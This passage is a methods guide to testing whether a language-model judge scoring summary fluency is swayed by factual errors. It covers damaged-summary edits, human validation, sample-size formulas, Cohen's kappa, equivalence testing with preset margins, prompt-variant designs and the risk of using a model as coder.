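Hu and colleagues, for example, damaged the fluency of the summary about Josh's tablet by inverting the word order, as in "Better than Apple are other brands, according to Brian". They damaged its accuracy by changing the tablet to a smartphone and Apple to Sony, which left the grammar and length almost unchanged. The harmless rewrite shows whether editing alone affects the score. One model can make all the edits, but it should come from a different family than the judge.

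The two kinds of damage should also change a similar amount of text, or the judge may respond more to the larger edit. Chen and colleagues checked this for their two kinds of overreaching claim, whose edits changed sentence length by a median of 5.0% and 5.3%.

Three people then compare each edited version with its original, without knowing which is which. They judge which has better sentences and which agrees better with the article, and they can call a tie on either question. A factual edit passes if most of them call a tie on the sentences and find the original more accurate. A fluency edit passes if most call a tie on accuracy and prefer the original's sentences. A harmless rewrite passes if most call a tie on both.

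Chen and colleagues decided in advance to exclude any kind of edit on which annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. But annotators can also agree that an edit failed. They agreed 85% of the time about edits that restated a single observation as a general truth, but only 26 of the 45 edits had the intended effect. Researchers should therefore report how many edits of each kind pass, since a strict filter may leave only the most obvious ones.

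Researchers need to collect extra summaries to make up for these losses. About 85% of Chen and colleagues' overreaching edits passed. If fluency and factual edits each pass at that rate independently, about 73% of the summaries will keep both. A researcher who needs 385 summaries would therefore need to start with about 530, plus a few more to cover faulty harmless rewrites.

### Running the judge

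The judge scores every version in a new conversation, once with the article and once without it. For 385 summaries, that makes 3,080 calls. The researcher sends them in random order over a short period and records the exact model version, so that an update can't affect one kind of edit more than another.

To measure the noise, the judge also scores each original a second time under both conditions, which adds 770 calls. If 15% of the scores change between identical calls and 45% change after factual damage, about a third of the changes after damage could have happened without it. The average difference between identical calls should be close to zero, and if it isn't, something probably changed during the test.

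The judge should reply in the format its users will see. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for only a score, its scores had an average correlation of 0.40 with human ratings across SummEval's four criteria. The average rose to 0.52 when the model wrote an analysis first. A judge that considers only fluency in one format may not do so in the other.

The damaged versions of a summary also make a good pair for a criterion-swap test, because one is accurate but badly written and the other is well written but inaccurate. The researcher shows the judge both versions with the article and asks either which is more fluent or which agrees better with the article. Asking each question in two wordings and with the summaries in both orders adds 3,080 calls, for a total of 6,930.

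For a given wording, a judge that guesses will answer both questions correctly in both orders about one time in 16, and a judge that always picks the first summary never will. Each question needs to be asked in both orders, because order can affect judgments on one criterion more than on another. In Uyar's test with biographies, Qwen's choice depended on the order for 39% of the reversed criteria, compared with 29% of all versions.

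The swap also shows whether the judge notices the factual errors at all, which a stable fluency score can't show.

### Coding the explanations

Two people read the explanations and decide whether each sentence is about fluency, as defined for the test, and whether the judge could support it with the material it received. The table shows codes for some possible sentences from a judge that didn't receive the article.

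| Sentence in the explanation | Scope | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "The second sentence has no verb." | On-criterion | Supported |
| "The final sentence contradicts the first." | Off-criterion | Supported |
| "The summary covers every important point in the article." | Off-criterion | Unsupported |
| "The sentences read as well as those in the article." | On-criterion | Unsupported |

The "Supported" labels apply only if the sentences are true. If the second sentence does have a verb, coders record a mistake rather than an unsupported claim. Coders split any sentence that makes two claims, such as "The summary is readable and accurate", and code each part.

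Coders can decide whether a remark is about fluency without knowing which version of the summary the judge saw or what score it gave. They should answer that question first, for all the explanations. They need the judge's full prompt to answer the question about support.

Raw agreement between coders can look better than it is when off-criterion remarks are rare. Suppose each coder marks 10% of the sentences as off-criterion. Even if they choose those sentences at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the sentences. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

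κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agree on 92% of the sentences, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.56, which is only moderate. They should then look for a gap in the definitions, revise them and code a new sample. They can settle the remaining disagreements by discussion, but the researcher should report the agreement from before the discussion.

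### Four measures

The first measure, D, is the average fall in the fluency score after each kind of damage, calculated as in Hu and colleagues' experiment. A rise counts as a negative fall, because otherwise random variation alone would make the average positive.

| Version | Average score with article | Fall | Average score without article | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.60 | – | 4.60 | – |
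| Harmless rewrite | 4.59 | 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.00 |
| Fluency damage | 3.40 | 1.20 | 3.38 | 1.22 |
| Factual damage | 4.20 | 0.40 | 4.55 | 0.05 |

The second measure is the fall in the fluency score after factual damage divided by its fall after fluency damage. For the article, it is 0.40 / 1.20, or 0.33, so factual errors lower this judge's score a third as much as bad sentences do. A judge that keeps to the criterion has a ratio near 0. A ratio of 1 means both kinds of damage lower the score equally.

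Without the article, the ratio is only 0.05 / 1.22, or 0.04, which helps explain the 0.33. Both conditions use the same damaged summaries, so if the wrong facts had made the sentences clumsier, the score would have fallen without the article too. This judge evidently compares the summary with the article and lowers the fluency score when they disagree. The user could fix most of the problem by leaving the article out of the prompt.

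The ratio also depends on the damage the researcher chooses. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, conflicting facts lowered GPT-3.5's fluency score by 2.80 points, wrong verb forms by 2.43 and inverted word order by 1.30. The same judge's ratio would be 1.15 if the fluency damage were wrong verb forms and 2.15 if it were inverted word order. The ratio is therefore useful for comparing judges or prompts on the same edited summaries, but not for comparing studies. It also becomes unstable if fluency damage barely lowers the score.

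The researcher should also report how the drops in score are distributed across the summaries. For a user who rejects every summary scored below 3, a large drop on a few summaries is worse than a small drop on all of them.

The other two measures come from the coding. The off-criterion remark rate is the share of explanations with at least one off-criterion remark, and the unsupported claim rate is the share with at least one unsupported claim. If 39 of 385 explanations contain an off-criterion remark, the rate is 10.1%. If the 385 explanations contain 1,540 sentences and 45 of those are off-criterion, the rate per sentence is only 2.9%. Either figure can be useful, as long as the researcher states whether it counts explanations or sentences.

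### How many explanations to code

The number of explanations depends on how precise the rate has to be. For a rate p and a margin of error m, at 95% confidence, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

To estimate a rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points, a researcher needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 385 explanations. Estimating it to within 1 point would take nine times as many. If none of the 385 explanations contains an off-criterion remark, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%.

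The formula assumes that the explanations are independent. Explanations of the same summary aren't, because a summary that prompts one remark about accuracy will probably prompt another. With k explanations per summary and a correlation of ρ between them, n explanations are equivalent to only n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the researcher collects five explanations for each of 77 summaries and the correlation is 0.5, the 385 explanations are equivalent to 128 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 3 points to about 5. Coding one explanation for each of 385 summaries is better.

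The same problem affects the score measures, since several edited versions share one original. To calculate the uncertainty of their results, Chen and colleagues drew whole original sentences at random, each with all its edits. For the fluency judge, the researcher would draw 385 summaries with replacement, recalculate both falls and the ratio, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results for each measure gives its interval.

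Comparing two prompts takes more data than estimating one rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the remark rate from 10% to 15%, a researcher needs about 680 explanations per prompt if the prompts use different summaries. Using the same summaries for both usually reduces this number.

### Why a non-significant difference doesn't show invariance

Suppose a researcher first tries the test on 20 summaries with the article supplied. Factual damage lowers the fluency score by 0.40 points on average, and the standard deviation of the differences is 1.0. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −0.07 to 0.87. It includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that factual errors have no effect, because the data are also compatible with a loss of almost a full point. With 385 summaries, the same average and standard deviation would give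 an interval from 0.30 to 0.50, which clearly shows a shift.

The small test couldn't separate a judge that ignores factual errors from one that penalises them heavily. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing for this situation. No test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter. The researcher first sets a margin, Δ, such as 0.25 points in either direction, and then tries to reject two possibilities: that the score falls by Δ or more, and that it rises by Δ or more. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the calculations, which for paired scores come to

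t_L = (D + Δ) / SE

t_U = (D − Δ) / SE

SE = √((SD₁² + SD₂² − 2r × SD₁ × SD₂) / N)

N is the number of summaries, SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the scores for the original and damaged versions, and r is the correlation between those scores. If both standard deviations are 1.0 and r is 0.5, SE is 0.051 for 385 summaries. Without the article, scores fell by an average of 0.05, so t_L is 5.9 and t_U is −3.9. Both meet the usual 5% thresholds (t_L above about 1.65 and t_U below about −1.65), so the researcher can conclude that any effect of factual damage is smaller than 0.25 points in this condition.

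A confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. The two versions count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the average drop is entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% chance of error. Without the article, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.13, well within the margin of ±0.25. With the article, it runs from 0.32 to 0.48, which is outside the margin, so the judge fails the test.

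A change in score can also be statistically significant and still pass. If the fall were 0.12 instead of 0.05, the 95% interval would exclude zero, but the 90% interval would still lie within the margin. The judge would be responding to factual errors, but by an amount the researcher had already decided was too small to matter.

### Setting the margin in advance

The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared ratings of two audio systems on a 5-point scale with a margin of ±0.25. The 90% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the systems counted as equivalent, but with a margin of 0.20 they would not have. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) found that a small change in the margin could alter a large share of its equivalence results. A researcher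 who picks the margin after seeing the scores can often get the result they prefer.

Tomek and colleagues suggest basing the margin on the smallest difference that would change a decision. Language model judges have no standard margin like the range drug regulators use to decide whether two versions of a medicine are equivalent. Suppose a developer uses the fluency scores to choose between systems that usually differ by half a point. If the more fluent system makes more factual errors, an off-criterion shift of 0.25 could hide half of its advantage, so the developer may want a smaller margin.

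Smaller margins need more summaries. With a standard deviation of 1.0 and a true shift of zero, Lakens's formula gives about 140 summaries for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.25, and 857 with a margin of 0.10. If researchers have no better basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to test for. With 385 summaries, that would be about 0.15, but this margin is based on the researchers' budget, not on how much harm a shift would do.

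The researcher can also report the smallest margin that the judge would have passed, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different kind of test. For the fluency judge, that margin is 0.13 without the article and 0.48 with it. Readers can then apply their own stricter or looser requirements. The researcher should still set a margin in advance if the result will determine whether anyone uses the judge. A plan written beforehand can also rule out the mistake of treating a failure to find a difference as equivalence, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) did.

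### Finding the cause in the prompt

If the judge strays from its criterion, the researcher can repeat the test on the same summaries, using prompts that each make one change to a baseline. The baseline prompt asks for a fluency score and one reason, and doesn't mention other features. Its system prompt only describes the task.

| Change to the baseline | Cause it isolates | Extra check |
|---|---|---|
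| Ask for five reasons instead of one | The judge fills the space with whatever it can find | Compare the rate per reason |
| Add "Ignore every feature except fluency" | The baseline never told the judge to exclude other features | Add a neutral sentence of the same length instead |
| Add "Assess overall quality and identify factual errors" to the system prompt | The judge is following a conflicting instruction | Add an equally long system instruction that doesn't conflict |

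The two-essay grading test combined the first and third of these causes, so its results can't show which, if either, led to the remark about redundancy. Comparing each variant with the baseline separates the causes.

The number of reasons needs the extra check because more reasons mean more opportunities to stray. If each reason has an independent 2% chance of being off-criterion, an explanation with five reasons has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one off-criterion remark, even though the judge is no more likely to stray on any one reason. If the rate per reason also rises, especially for the fourth and fifth reasons, asking for more reasons is probably causing the judge to go beyond the criterion.

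A judge told to ignore other features may stop mentioning factual errors but still take off points for them, which would make the problem harder to see. The researcher therefore needs all four measures for each prompt. It also matters how far the score falls when fluency is damaged, because the instruction may make the judge less responsive in general. Such instructions have helped some judges and made others worse, so the researcher needs to test each judge separately.

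A factorial design tests every combination of prompt features, so it can show how they interact, which changing one at a time can't. Three features with two settings each require eight prompts. Suppose the off-criterion remark rate is 4% at baseline, 14% with five reasons and 12% with the conflicting system prompt. If the two effects added up, the rate with both would be 4 + 10 + 8 = 22%. If it is 30% instead, each feature increases the other's effect, perhaps because a judge asked for five reasons takes the extra ones from the system prompt. The design also shows whether the instruction to ignore other features can cancel the effect of the conflicting system prompt.

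Coding the explanations makes the full design expensive. With eight prompts and 385 explanations per prompt, each coder has to read 3,080 explanations. A researcher with less money can run all eight prompts to collect the scores, which need no coding, and code only the explanations from the baseline and the three variants that each make one change.

These comparisons identify causes in the prompt. If the judge departs from the criterion just as often with every version of the prompt, the cause may be its training, which can't be investigated with this test.

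### How the results can mislead

A judge that always gives the same score would pass the equivalence test, so the researcher should also set in advance a minimum drop in score, such as half a point, for text with damaged fluency. If the score drops by less than that, the equivalence result is uninformative.

| Fall after fluency damage | Fall after factual damage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
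| Clear | Within the margin | The score keeps to fluency, at least for these kinds of damage |
| Clear | Beyond the margin | Off-criterion score shift |
| Little or none | Beyond the margin | Criterion substitution |
| Little or none | Within the margin | The judge barely responds to the text |

The problem can also arise with human raters. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) had ten professional translators score Korean translations on a 100-point scale. Some documents came from one translation system, while others mixed passages from several and so were inconsistent. The average scores were 86.11 and 86.93, equivalent within a preset margin of 3 points. In a separate check, three raters compared matching passages and identified the one that read as a single translator's work 87.3% of the time. People could evidently notice the inconsistency,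 but the scores, which were given segment by segment, didn't reflect it. Without the separate check, the equivalent scores might have suggested that the mixed documents were just as coherent.

The rating scale can hide a shift in a similar way, because a judge that can give only whole numbers may respond slightly to a factual error without changing its score. Averaging many answers at a higher temperature may reveal the shift. But if users will see only one answer, the researcher should also report the result for single answers.

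Using a second language model to code the explanations saves money, but that model may share the judge's faults. A coder that also treats accuracy as part of fluency will label remarks about factual errors as on-criterion. If it misses half of the off-criterion remarks, a true rate of 10% will be measured as 5%.

Choosing a coder from another company doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of written text. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. For a second classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive language models repeated the same errors. The models were scoring texts rather than coding explanations,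 and some of these "errors" may reflect unstated habits of the human raters. Even so, agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right.

A researcher who still wants to use a model as a coder should have two people code a random sample of the explanations it coded, without seeing its labels. The sample has to include explanations that the model labeled as free of off-criterion remarks, because its missed cases will be there. The researcher should also check the model's labels separately for each judge and prompt, because a coder that misses more remarks from one judge than from another can make the worse judge look better.
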